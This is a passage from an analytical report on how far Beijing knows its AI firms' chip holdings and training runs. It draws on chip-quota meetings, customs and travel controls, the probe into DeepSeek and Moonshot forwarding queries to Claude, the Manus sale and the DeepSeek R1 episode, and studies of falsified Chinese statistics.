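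All these questions concern purchases of one American chip. Even 200,000 H200s would add only about 7% to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates for the whole country. A firm could answer every question truthfully without mentioning the Nvidia chips it bought before the controls, the Huawei chips in its other data centres, the capacity it rents abroad, or any smuggled chips. A careful official would ask about these as background to a request. But a firm with smuggled chips would have a further reason to omit them, because they weaken its case for buying more.

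### Why firms might exaggerate

The numbers came from the firms, and firms that compete for a quota have reason to ask for more than they need. Supply chain researchers call this shortage gaming. Suppose that five firms each need 60,000 chips and that officials share out 200,000 in proportion to the requests. If all five request what they need, each gets 40,000. If one firm asks for 120,000 and the others still ask for 60,000, it gets about 67,000 and the others get about 33,000 each. If all five double their requests, each gets 40,000 again, but officials see requests for 600,000 chips when the firms need only 300,000.

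How Beijing divided the H200s is not known, and the less it relied on a fixed formula, the less firms would have gained by exaggerating their needs. A firm also had little to gain by asking for more than the 100,000 chips that Washington would let it buy. It would have to pay for them, at about 30 billion yuan for a full allowance, and if it won a large quota and failed to use it, it would have to explain why the next time it applied. Total requests of over 400,000 could still be mostly genuine, given how short of computing power Chinese laboratories were.

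In August 2025, officials wanted the firms to buy Chinese chips, so a firm with a large order for H20s had reason to make the order sound small, temporary or unavoidable. Four months later, the same firm had reason to make its needs sound large. An agency with both answers could easily catch the worst distortions by comparing them and asking about the difference. It would need to have collected both answers itself or obtained them from another agency.

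Even an honest firm could not have answered very accurately in December 2025. It had a few days to estimate its demand for a chip whose Chinese price and delivery dates were still uncertain, and whose import the government might forbid. Such an estimate is mainly useful for deciding whether the country wants tens of thousands of chips or hundreds of thousands. Beijing faced roughly that decision, so the question was sensible, but the estimates would be a poor basis for deciding which firm could start a large run in March.

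### Does a question show ignorance?

Sceptics can take these episodes as evidence that Beijing did not know its own firms' position. Officials would have had less need for emergency meetings if party organisations, state shareholders and existing records had supplied regular figures on chips.

People who think the party-state knows a lot about its firms can fairly reply that officials' questions don't necessarily show ignorance. A superior who asks "Why are you doing this?" often already knows the answer and wants the behaviour to stop. In August 2025, officials asked Tencent and ByteDance why they needed Nvidia chips when they could buy Chinese ones, which reads very much like a warning. The CAC could have asked this even if it had a complete list of the firms' orders, so the episode is weak evidence of how much the agency knew.

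The reply is less convincing for December. The officials evidently wanted the numbers, because if they had only wanted to warn the firms, they would not have asked for estimates, promised to compile those of several firms, and put off the decision until that was done. But they were asking about future demand for a product that had just become available, which no party committee or board director could have reported in advance. The episode therefore shows that officials lacked a forecast, but they may already have had a count of the chips the firms held.

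The applications of July 2026 are weak evidence of whether officials already had the information they requested. Governments routinely require applicants to state facts already on file, partly so that they can hold the applicant responsible for errors. It would be stronger evidence of prior knowledge if officials had rejected a firm's figure because it conflicted with their own. The press accounts describe no such case, although a firm would be unlikely to publicize one.

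The meetings are clear evidence that officials can reach the major firms quickly. Within days of an announcement in Washington, officials had met with the country's largest technology firms and were collecting estimates. If Beijing announced a pause on large training runs, it could probably get a declaration from every major firm in about a week, though the declarations might not be honest. Few companies can afford a leading cluster, so a meeting with one or two dozen firms might cover most of those that matter.

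### The commerce ministry's meetings on unreleased models

In June and early July 2026, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with AI firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and NDRC officials attended, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three people familiar with the talks. They discussed whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including some that the firms had not yet released. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under national security law, and of limiting who may fund AI start-ups.

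These meetings are most relevant to the last of the five facts, what the finished model can do. A ministry that wants to restrict "the most advanced" models has to decide which models those are, and for unreleased ones it relies largely on what the firms tell it. The talks could also reveal something about the timing of training. If a firm says that a model will be ready in September, officials can infer that its main training run is under way or already over. They would learn of the run too late to prevent it from starting, but possibly in time to stop the release.

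The sources describe what officials proposed but not what the firms disclosed. The firms may have spoken only in general terms, without describing any particular unreleased model. Such talks would still be enough for the ministry to draft its rules, since the draft export controls that followed in October covered leading models as a category.

The officials had a motive to ask about specific abilities. Two of the sources said that the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, because it might find and exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. An official with that concern would want to know whether the next Qwen or GLM model could do the same. The CAC's filing process does not test for this ability, so a ministry could first hear at such a meeting that a Chinese model was good at breaking into networks.

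Firms would have reason to give modest answers. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all have customers or users abroad, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had just attracted attention in Silicon Valley for coming close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. A firm that called its next model a great advance could lose the right to offer it overseas. But the same firm would want to sound ambitious when it applied for H200s, since officials are unlikely to give scarce chips to a company with ordinary plans. Alibaba and ByteDance faced both sets of questions in the same summer. An official who heard both answers would have a better idea of the truth than either ministry alone, and this is at least possible because the NDRC attended the commerce ministry's meetings.

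These meetings do unusually well on the last of the four steps, getting information to a body that can act, because two central agencies heard directly whatever the firms said. The Ministry of Commerce can restrict exports, and the NDRC had that April ordered the American company Meta to undo its purchase of the start-up Manus.

Some Chinese lawyers have proposed rules that would make the exchange routine. At a round table in May 2026, summarised in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court, participants proposed three tiers for open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would make a simple filing, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or within China. Officials could not place a model in a tier without knowing what it could do, so firms would have to disclose test results before release. If Beijing adopted the proposal,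 officials would record the fifth fact in a formal register instead of learning it through occasional meetings. Firms would not have to report their chips or the size of the training run unless officials used one of them to separate the tiers.

### Inspections

An inspection would be the obvious way to check what a firm says at a meeting. Inspectors could, for example, compare a data centre's electricity bill with the number of chips the firm declared. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because it requires access to the software that schedules jobs on the cluster and someone who can read its logs. The Cybersecurity Law gives the CAC a basis for inspecting networks, and intelligence officers have broader powers of entry, but the accounts of the chip meetings and the commerce ministry's talks do not mention any data centre visits. Officials may have made such visits without publicity.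 The CAC's investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot in September 2026 concerned the handling of user data, and would have touched on computing power only in passing, if at all.

Customs checks are better documented. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs officers had begun stricter checks on shipments of Nvidia chips at major ports, to make sure that firms were following the guidance against buying them. Unlike the meetings, these checks and import licences together let the government count chips without relying on firms' own figures. When ByteDance's 10,000 H200s entered the mainland, the officials who licensed them and the officers who cleared them could each count them.

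Customs officers see only a small part of the total. They see chips that pass openly through the port, but smugglers try to hide theirs. They cannot see chips that stay in Hong Kong or in a rented data centre in South-East Asia, where mainland inspectors have no authority. They also do not track legally imported chips after they leave the port, although the firm could lend them, rent them out or move them to another city the following month.

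### Approval for foreign travel

Since early 2026 the government has also required some leading AI staff at private firms to get approval before they travel abroad. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report from May, says the rule applies to start-up founders, researchers and executives at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some AI engineers previously had to report their trips but did not need permission. Beijing has long restricted the movements of nuclear scientists and managers of state firms, but seldom those of people in private companies.

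The authorities choose people for the list by judging their importance to the country, not simply by rank or employer. To do this well, they have to know who does what inside a laboratory. Publications and conference talks would identify many of the leading researchers. But the engineer who keeps a cluster of 50,000 chips running may never have published anything, and officials would probably have to ask the firm for that name. If they did, the list is a rough guide to who knows the answers to the first four of the five questions, though it doesn't contain the answers themselves.

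An application to travel presumably gives a destination, dates and a purpose, which could occasionally help establish the second fact, where the chips are. If the people who run a firm's clusters kept flying to the same city in Malaysia, an attentive official might conclude that the firm had computing capacity there. But engineers also travel to see customers, attend conferences and go on holiday, and an official who approves trips to prevent leaks has no particular reason to look for data centres.

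The Next Web reports that top engineers at some AI firms hand their passports to their employer, on the grounds that their work could involve state or commercial secrets. The publication says it is often unclear whether this is company policy or government guidance. The practice began at DeepSeek after the success of its R1 model. If the company decides who may travel, it has the records, and the government would have to ask for them.

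In September 2026, some executives in AI and chipmaking learned that their spouses and children would also need approval even for short trips abroad, according to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of another Bloomberg report. It was unclear whether this applied to the relatives of everyone on the list. Officials learn nothing more about chips or models from this requirement, since relatives do not know the firms' technical plans, but it makes displeasing the authorities riskier for executives.

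A published regulation now supports part of this. Since 15 September 2026, the State Council's rules on entry and exit have allowed officials to impose exit bans on citizens who have broken rules on technology imports and exports and may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, who considers the terms vague and easy to adjust. The rules punish or prevent certain conduct but do not require firms to report on their research.

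The travel system is therefore useful as a source of information mainly because it identifies people whom officials could question. An official with the list could bypass the company's representative and question the engineer in charge of the cluster, who knows more, has had less time to prepare an answer, and may soon want permission to attend a conference abroad. The engineer might be more candid than the firm's managers would like. The press accounts give no sign that officials have used the list this way, and its stated purpose is to keep knowledge from leaving China.

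## What regulators knew in three recent cases

In September 2026 CAC staff reportedly visited the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot and questioned executives and employees about user data that may have reached Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. This is one of three events that help show what officials knew about an AI firm and when they knew it. The others are Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus in December 2025 and a meeting between China's premier and DeepSeek's founder in January 2025, a week before the company became world-famous.

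When a regulator acts, it must have known by that date, but it might have known for a year and seen no reason to act. Checking what was public at the time helps show how officials found out. They probably learned from a publication if they acted within days of it, but they must have had a source of their own if they acted before anything was public.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and the queries sent to Claude

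The firms' dispute with Anthropic began over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). The White House made a similar charge in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied the American accusations. So by the spring, some Chinese officials knew at least that Americans were accusing these firms of distillation.

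On 10 September Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that Moonshot and DeepSeek had also passed their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Someone who asked Moonshot's Kimi model a question could receive an answer written by Claude. Anthropic said that in one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, which mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot kept some of the exchanges to train its own models. DeepSeek tried to detect customers using coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and sent some of their requests to Claude.

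The examples were embarrassing for Beijing. One Moonshot user loaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, some outside military sites, to see whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic believes this user is linked to the Chinese military. An engineer building a system for a large state-owned company revealed internal code and working login details. DeepSeek's customers included developers of a case-management system for a city police force.

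Anthropic competes with both firms, so it is not a neutral source. It could see the requests sent to its servers but had to infer who was behind the accounts.

The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported the investigation on 22 September, citing people with knowledge of the matter. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency that relayed Western reporting, described the office visits and interviews. Officials wanted to know how serious the leak was and feared it had exposed military, police and company data to the American side. The Israeli news site Ynet adds that officials were examining whether the firms had broken China's rules on data transfers.

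The investigation was still open on 22 September, and the CAC had not decided on a penalty (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). Neither company had commented publicly. By the next day, other Chinese AI firms had begun their own audits (Rahmoune, 2026, *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête*). China Mobile and China Telecom joined DeepSeek's second funding round that autumn, which would be a little surprising if the central government had expected the company to be in serious trouble.

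The CAC very probably learned of the forwarded queries from Anthropic. It acted within twelve days of Anthropic's report and summoned the seven firms Anthropic had named: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Working from its own information, it would probably not have picked the same seven. A reporter for The Information, quoted by Stan, wrote that the CAC then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. The CAC is also unlikely to have knowingly let police and military material flow to an American company all summer.

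People inside both firms knew, since somebody had to write the software that picked out requests and forwarded them. Some of these engineers may well have been Party members. Either they told nobody outside the firm, or what they said never reached an official who would act on it. The CAC's tests of new models were not much help either, because an official typing trial questions into DeepSeek's chat window would not have been using a coding tool, so the software would probably not have forwarded the questions. The national AI fund had only recently bought its 0.28% of DeepSeek. It had the right to inspect invoices and might have found payments to a company that resold access to Claude, but only if somebody had thought to look for them.

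Anthropic may have known things about Chinese training that Beijing did not. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor training runs, and that Alibaba used it to help build the internal systems with which it develops models. If so, Anthropic could have seen signs of some of these runs while they were under way. It is unclear how much it could tell about their size.

### The American agencies on Beijing's knowledge

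Two days before Anthropic's report, three American security agencies suggested that the Chinese government knew what its firms were doing. Their joint advisory on distillation (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) of copying American models since at least late 2024.

The advisory's summary says the firms are doing this "Likely with Chinese government awareness". A later passage says the Chinese AI sector turned to distillation "Likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". American intelligence agencies normally use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80%, so if NSA, CISA and FBI followed that convention, they saw a fair chance that they were wrong. Neither passage names a Chinese ministry, says when officials found out, or cites evidence. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that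 the agencies described Beijing as aware of the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them.

Awareness also proves little, because a Chinese official could have learned of the alleged distillation from the news in February. The advisory would be more informative if it showed that officials knew in late 2024, before the accusations were widely known. Intelligence agencies may have intercepted messages that they cannot publish, but the advisory is careless about dates elsewhere. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025.

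China's replies, as reported, do not address what the government knew. According to The Next Web, embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. Sputnik reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, and asked Washington to stop making false accusations.

The advisory and the CAC's investigation concern different conduct, so they conflict less than they first seem to. Officials may have long known that Chinese laboratories trained on American models' answers, and tolerated it because it helped the laboratories catch up. They could still have not known about the forwarded customer requests, which the advisory's passages on official knowledge do not mention.

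The CAC's choice of targets supports this reading. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, more than four times the combined total for Moonshot and DeepSeek, yet Stan reports that the investigation did not focus on Alibaba's campaign. The CAC apparently cared much more about Chinese data going abroad than about Chinese firms distilling American models. Data protection is its job, though, so its lack of interest in distillation is only modest evidence that the government as a whole approved.

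### Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or data analysis for a user. Butterfly Effect, a start-up with Chinese founders and offices in Beijing and Wuhan, released it in March 2025. Manus ran largely on other companies' models, including Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the firm had little need for large training runs of its own.

Officials quickly noticed the company behind Manus. Within weeks, state television covered Manus, and the Beijing city government announced that Monica, an earlier assistant from the same company, had completed its filing as a generative AI service. That summer the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut much of its staff in China. The press reported the move in July, and no ministry objected publicly.

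On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Liu Yuan of ZhenFund, an early investor, told the Chinese outlet LatePost that the negotiations had taken little more than ten days. On 8 January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said that it and other departments would examine whether the deal complied with China's rules on export controls, technology exports and outbound investment. In April the NDRC ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

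The move to Singapore was public knowledge, so officials who did nothing about it in the summer of 2025 were probably tolerating it, or had not yet decided that it mattered. They may have changed their minds when Meta turned out to be the buyer, because China loses much more when a start-up's engineers go to one of the largest American technology companies than when the start-up moves to Singapore to find customers.

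The sale itself seems to have caught regulators unprepared. The first public sign of official concern came ten days after Meta's announcement, and a government that had known of the talks and disliked them could have stopped the deal more easily before the signing. Some people in China presumably knew, since Tencent and ZhenFund were shareholders and the company could hardly have sold itself without telling them. But if the negotiations were as short as Liu described, even a willing informant would have had only about a week to reach the right official, and a quarterly board meeting or party review would probably have come too late.

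In the same month as its order to Meta, the NDRC began requiring three AI firms to get clearance before they accepted American capital. This suggests that it had no advance notice of the talks, since the requirement makes most sense if Beijing did not expect to hear of such deals by other means. An official may still have heard of the talks and let them go ahead, perhaps because the company was now Singaporean and it was unclear who in Beijing was responsible. The commerce ministry and the NDRC may also have learned of them at different times.

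The order was probably a message to other founders that moving abroad does not put a company out of Beijing's reach, and some observers would see that as its main purpose. But this reveals little about what the government knew beforehand, since it could have sent the same message whether it heard of the sale in November or learned of it from Meta's website.

The case is good evidence of Beijing's power over a firm after the fact, even one that had left the country. Meta can return shares, but it keeps what it learned about the product in the meantime. This power is less useful for a training run, because a government that discovers a finished model can order the company to delete it but then has to make sure that no copy survives.

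### The premier and DeepSeek's founder

On 20 January 2025 Premier Li Qiang met scholars, business people and others in Beijing to hear their views on the draft of the government's annual work report. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, spoke at the meeting, and state media published the speakers' names. On the same day DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price. A week later, Nvidia's share price fell 17% in a day as investors reacted to the news.

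The premier's staff must have picked Liang, DeepSeek's founder, for a small meeting on national policy before R1 was famous, presumably at least a few days before its release. Most people outside the field had not heard of DeepSeek at the time. Of the three cases, this one best supports the view that the party-state knows what goes on inside its AI firms.

However, they could have learned from public AI news alone that Liang was worth inviting to the premier's meeting. In May 2024 DeepSeek cut its prices so sharply that larger Chinese firms had to follow. In August its researchers published a paper describing a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. A preview of R1 went online in November. On 26 December, 25 days before the meeting, DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1, with a long technical report that specialists around the world read closely.

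Beijing may also have learned about DeepSeek through private channels. Officials in Hangzhou, where the company is based, had good reason to promote a successful local firm, and a party branch could have passed on good news that DeepSeek was happy to share. State shareholders can be ruled out as a source because, as Yang, Liu and Osawa report, Liang had funded DeepSeek entirely from his own wealth until its 2026 fundraising.

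Officials may not have understood how good R1 was. The work-report meeting covered the economy and society in general, and the published accounts do not mention a briefing on the model. The authorities restricted travel by DeepSeek's engineers only after R1's success. If they had grasped the model's importance in December, they would have had some reason to restrict travel then, although foreign companies may have had little interest in poaching the engineers until R1 made them famous.

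On training, officials could read a good deal in DeepSeek's own publications. According to the technical report, V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China:

2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours ≈ 57 days

The figure became public only after the run was over, and it does not show how many chips the company had in total. The report's cost estimate of about $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments. The NSA, CISA and FBI call that estimate misleading because it also leaves out the cost of data that DeepSeek took from American models. If they are right, an official who relied on the technical report would have understood the final run fairly well but had a poor idea of the research, experiments and data behind it.

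R1 needed far less computing power. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that the additional training, on top of V3, used 512 H800s for a little under two weeks. A rule requiring firms to report runs on 10,000 or more chips would have missed both V3 and R1. To get warning of a model like R1, officials would have needed someone who understood the research, not just a list of large clusters.

### Public knowledge, private knowledge and chips

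The three cases involve five separate things officials might have known. In each case, officials took their first visible step after the facts, or at least the accusation, had become public.

| What officials might have known | When it became public | First visible official step | Likeliest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms were distilling Claude | February 2026 | Embassy denial, by spring 2026 | American accusations, perhaps the firms themselves earlier |
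| DeepSeek and Moonshot were forwarding users' queries | 10 September 2026 | Summonses and office visits, by 22 September | Anthropic's report |
| Manus was moving to Singapore | By July 2025 | None until the sale | The press, perhaps local officials |
| Meta was buying Manus | 29 December 2025 | Commerce ministry statement, 8 January 2026 | Meta's announcement |
| DeepSeek was a leading laboratory | During 2024 | Premier's meeting, 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek's publications, perhaps local officials |

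This pattern is partly a result of how outsiders find cases. If a party secretary at another laboratory had told the CAC in June that the firm was sending queries to Claude, and the CAC had quietly made it stop, no newspaper would have written about it. The informal channels may have had such successes, so nobody can use three public cases to estimate how often they work.

The state's failure to learn something is still informative when it had strong reasons to want to know. The forwarded queries are the clearest example, because they involved military and police data, two firms at once, and a regulator responsible for this very problem. Another body, such as the Ministry of State Security, may have known and not told the CAC. But a security officer who knew that surveillance footage from outside military sites was reaching an American company would have had strong reason to stop it, and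 Anthropic observed the traffic for weeks, so the simplest explanation is that the authorities did not know.

The investigation may also have been a signal to the rest of the industry to stop using American models. Summoning all seven firms would serve that purpose, and the audits Rahmoune mentions suggest that other companies understood it that way. A signal to the wider public seems less likely, because the news came from unnamed people rather than a CAC announcement. The CAC could have wanted both to frighten the firms and to find out what had happened.

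These cases suggest that Beijing is able to find out what AI firms are doing. Within twelve days of a foreign publication, the CAC had called in seven companies and questioned staff at two of them. But it had been told where to look. Anthropic noticed the queries because they arrived on its own servers, and Meta announced the Manus purchase itself. Foreign companies might have no similar evidence of a secret training run on a firm's own chips in China.

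None of the three cases directly concerns chip counts. Press reports on the CAC's visits to DeepSeek's and Moonshot's offices mention only data, though its staff could also have asked about computing power, perhaps to learn whether a chip shortage was one reason for sending customers to Claude. The Manus review concerned ownership and technology exports. In the third case, the figures known to have been available to officials were those DeepSeek had published.

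## Where information is lost between firm and ministry

China's central bank holds records of restricted Nvidia chips, and quite possibly no one there has noticed. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), a New York Times report, describes hundreds of pages of filings on property that firms had pledged as security for loans. The filings list nearly 400 servers at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui, most of them with H100 or H200 chips. At the usual eight chips per server, that makes about 3,200 chips. Nvidia's name does not appear in the filings. The machines are listed as "AI high-performance servers" or "modules", with serial numbers that the reporters looked up on the websites of the manufacturers, Super Micro and Gigabyte.

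The information had reached a central state body, which is further than most reports from a party branch are likely to get. But the bank keeps such records so that lenders can check whether someone has already pledged property, and a serial number is enough for that. Its staff had no reason to look up the chips or tell the planning agency about them.

### Why firms keep quiet

Breaking American export rules is not in itself an offence in China, so a firm with restricted chips has more to fear from a leak than from Beijing. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a Shanghai company that wanted to borrow 96 million yuan. It offered as security a rack of Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The lender's filing included the serial number, and Bloomberg identified the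 rack within weeks. A firm that gave the CAC a full list of its chips would run a similar risk if the list leaked.

The government has some of the same worries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) reports that announcements of new Chinese supercomputers often led to American sanctions in the late 2010s and early 2020s. In 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, an international ranking of supercomputers. Officials who learned from this may prefer not to have firms' chip numbers in writing, even if they would like to know them.

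Chinese AI firms' use of chips abroad is becoming as sensitive as their use of smuggled ones. In mid-November 2026 Chinese developers were hurrying to secure Nvidia capacity because they feared American limits on remote use, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026). A rule restricting remote access took effect on 19 November, as Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, but expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company this dependent on foreign data centres has good reason not to tell anyone which ones it uses.

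Training plans are also commercial secrets. A rival that knew the size and start date of a run could estimate when the next model would arrive and how good it might be. Some rivals are state-owned. China Telecom, which bought into DeepSeek in 2026, develops its own models, and one of its training runs is among the largest Chinese runs that Pilz and colleagues list. A private laboratory may reasonably wonder whether a figure it gives to a ministry will reach a state-owned rival.

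A firm that reports its Nvidia chips may also receive an order to buy Chinese ones. According to Yu, the government supports Huawei and other domestic chipmakers through procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance to state-linked data centres. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes plans for a national computing grid that would cost about $295 billion and run mostly on domestic chips. If a firm said it had 50,000 Nvidia chips and wanted 50,000 more, officials could easily ask it to buy half of the new ones from Huawei. The switch would hurt the firm, because Chinese chips may fall short of their theoretical speed without software as mature as Nvidia's.

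### Secretaries and host cities

A party secretary who is also a senior manager has the same reasons to keep quiet, and some personal ones. The secretary's bonus, and perhaps shares in the company, may depend on the next model, and colleagues would soon suspect the secretary if the date of a large run leaked. The secretary also risks little by staying silent, since the party body above mostly assesses party-building. Silence may not even feel disloyal, because the Party wants China to have leading AI models and a secretary could sincerely believe that protecting the firm's chip supply serves that goal better than reporting it.

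City governments gain tax revenue, jobs and prestige from successful developers, and they also provide some of their funding. The Business Times reports that a second company obtained 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm wholly owned by a local government agency in Shanghai. The loan documents described a server with Blackwell chips, so part of the local state had a description of restricted hardware about a year before the press did. The leasing firm probably had no duty to report it, and an official who reported it would have endangered both the loan and a local business.

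This protection has limits, because city governments have little reason to hide clusters they are proud of, and many advertise their computing centres. They are more likely to keep quiet about where the chips came from, or about a run that Beijing might want to stop.

### Reading a cluster specification

Suppose that a report does go up, and that it describes a new cluster in the firm's own terms. To judge what the cluster could train, the reader has to avoid several mistakes, most of which Pilz and colleagues faced when they compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers:

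- **Precision.** Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, and Chinese announcements often omit which precision they assume. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so "10 exaflops" could mean 10,000 H100s or 5,000.
- **Chip type.** An H20 has about a seventh of an H100's raw computing power, although it can be as good at answering users' questions. For training, 10,000 H20s are therefore worth roughly 1,400 H100s.
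- **Units.** Some Chinese sources count racks. A rack of the newest Nvidia type holds 72 chips, while an older one might hold 16 or 32.
- **Network.** Chips with slow connections between them are inefficient for large training runs. But a firm can upgrade the network for perhaps 10% to 20% of the cluster's cost, so a cluster that is unsuitable today may be suitable next year.

A district party worker or a career propaganda official would probably get most of these wrong, but the state has plenty of people who would not. MIIT's research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, publishes studies of the country's computing power. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, runs large AI clusters, and China Telecom has trained large models. An engineer at any of them could use a good specification to estimate how long a training run would take.

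The reports first reach people who may not realise they need an engineer's help. Beijing could largely solve this problem by sending firms a short form that a party worker could forward without understanding the answers.

### Fragmented authoritarianism

A report that someone has understood still has to reach an agency that can act on it. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied how China made decisions about energy, including the Three Gorges dam. They found that below the top leaders, ministries and provinces had to bargain because they could seldom give each other orders. Scholars call this "fragmented authoritarianism". A province has the same rank as a ministry, so neither commands the other. A local office usually answers to both a ministry and the local government, which tends to control the office's budget and appointments.

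The theory is a fairly good fit for the agencies that deal with AI. The NDRC, MIIT, the commerce ministry and the CAC all have ministerial rank. Each has its own reasons for collecting information, and an agency that hands over its figures may lose some of its say in the decision.

Information is also split between regions. Yu describes a national programme that has put computing hubs in western and northern regions such as Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, where land and power are cheap. If a Hangzhou company trains a model in Inner Mongolia, officials there may know about the building and its power supply, while the company's party organisation and model filings are in Zhejiang. The loan that paid for the servers may appear only in the central bank's records, and no one's ordinary job includes combining all three sets of information.

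Lieberthal and Oksenberg were writing about the 1980s, though, and Xi Jinping has since moved much authority to party commissions that outrank the ministries. The CAC also serves as the office of one such commission, which Xi heads, so it can take a matter to him without first getting the other agencies to agree. The NDRC also attended the commerce ministry's meetings on unreleased models, which suggests that agencies do share information on AI when they consider it urgent.

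### False growth figures

*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measures how far Chinese local governments distort the GDP figures they send to Beijing. Local statistical bureaus are formally branches of the National Bureau of Statistics, but local governments pay them and promote their staff. Local leaders are also rewarded for growth and investment, so they have both a motive and the means to exaggerate.

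The provinces' GDP figures should add up to the national total, but from the mid-2000s their sum exceeded it by about 5%. The gap appeared in investment, where officials had most to gain from reporting high figures. In 2016 the provinces' combined investment figure exceeded the national statistics bureau's by about 13% of GDP, while their consumption figures hardly differed from the bureau's.

The bureau knew about the exaggeration and corrected for it. Chen and colleagues tested the corrections against value-added tax receipts and found them roughly accurate until 2007 or 2008 but too small afterwards. They estimated that the growth rate from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points below the official one. A second method, which used electricity consumption, rail freight, satellite images of night-time lights and other data, also suggested that the corrections were too small. The bureau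 may have had its own reasons to publish strong growth, so China's leaders may have known more than the official figures showed.

The motive to misreport also applies to compute, but the size of the error in output figures is a poor guide to the error in compute figures. National output combines figures from a vast number of firms, so some errors cancel out, whereas a single laboratory's chip count could be accurate or could omit half the chips. The direction of the error is also harder to predict. A city that promotes itself as a computing hub has reason to overstate its total capacity, even if it conceals one company's restricted chips. MIIT's national totals could therefore be too high even when its figures for particular firms are too low.

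Since 2012 large industrial firms have entered their figures directly into a national database, but Chen and colleagues note that local governments can still find ways to skew them. An online form for chips would have the same weakness, and the firms would have their own reasons to give wrong figures.

Beijing would do better to compare what firms report with records that are harder for them to falsify. Li Keqiang, who later became premier, reportedly did this as party secretary of Liaoning province in the 2000s, when he distrusted the province's GDP figures and looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans instead. Electricity use and bank loans would also help Beijing check what firms report about their chips. So would the tax authorities' invoices for servers that firms bought openly in China, although smugglers have good reason to avoid proper invoices.

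### Automated air monitors

Air pollution offers a clearer test, because China changed how cities reported it while leaving the instruments in place. Before the change, local environmental bureaus collected readings and sent them to Beijing without outside checks. They could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. From about 2012 to 2014, the government connected the monitors to a system that sent readings to Beijing in real time and raised an alert when nearby stations disagreed.

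*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compares pollution readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city switched to automated monitoring. If the old figures had been reported honestly, there should have been no sudden change on the day of the switch. Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after the switch. Satellite measurements showed no such jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier.

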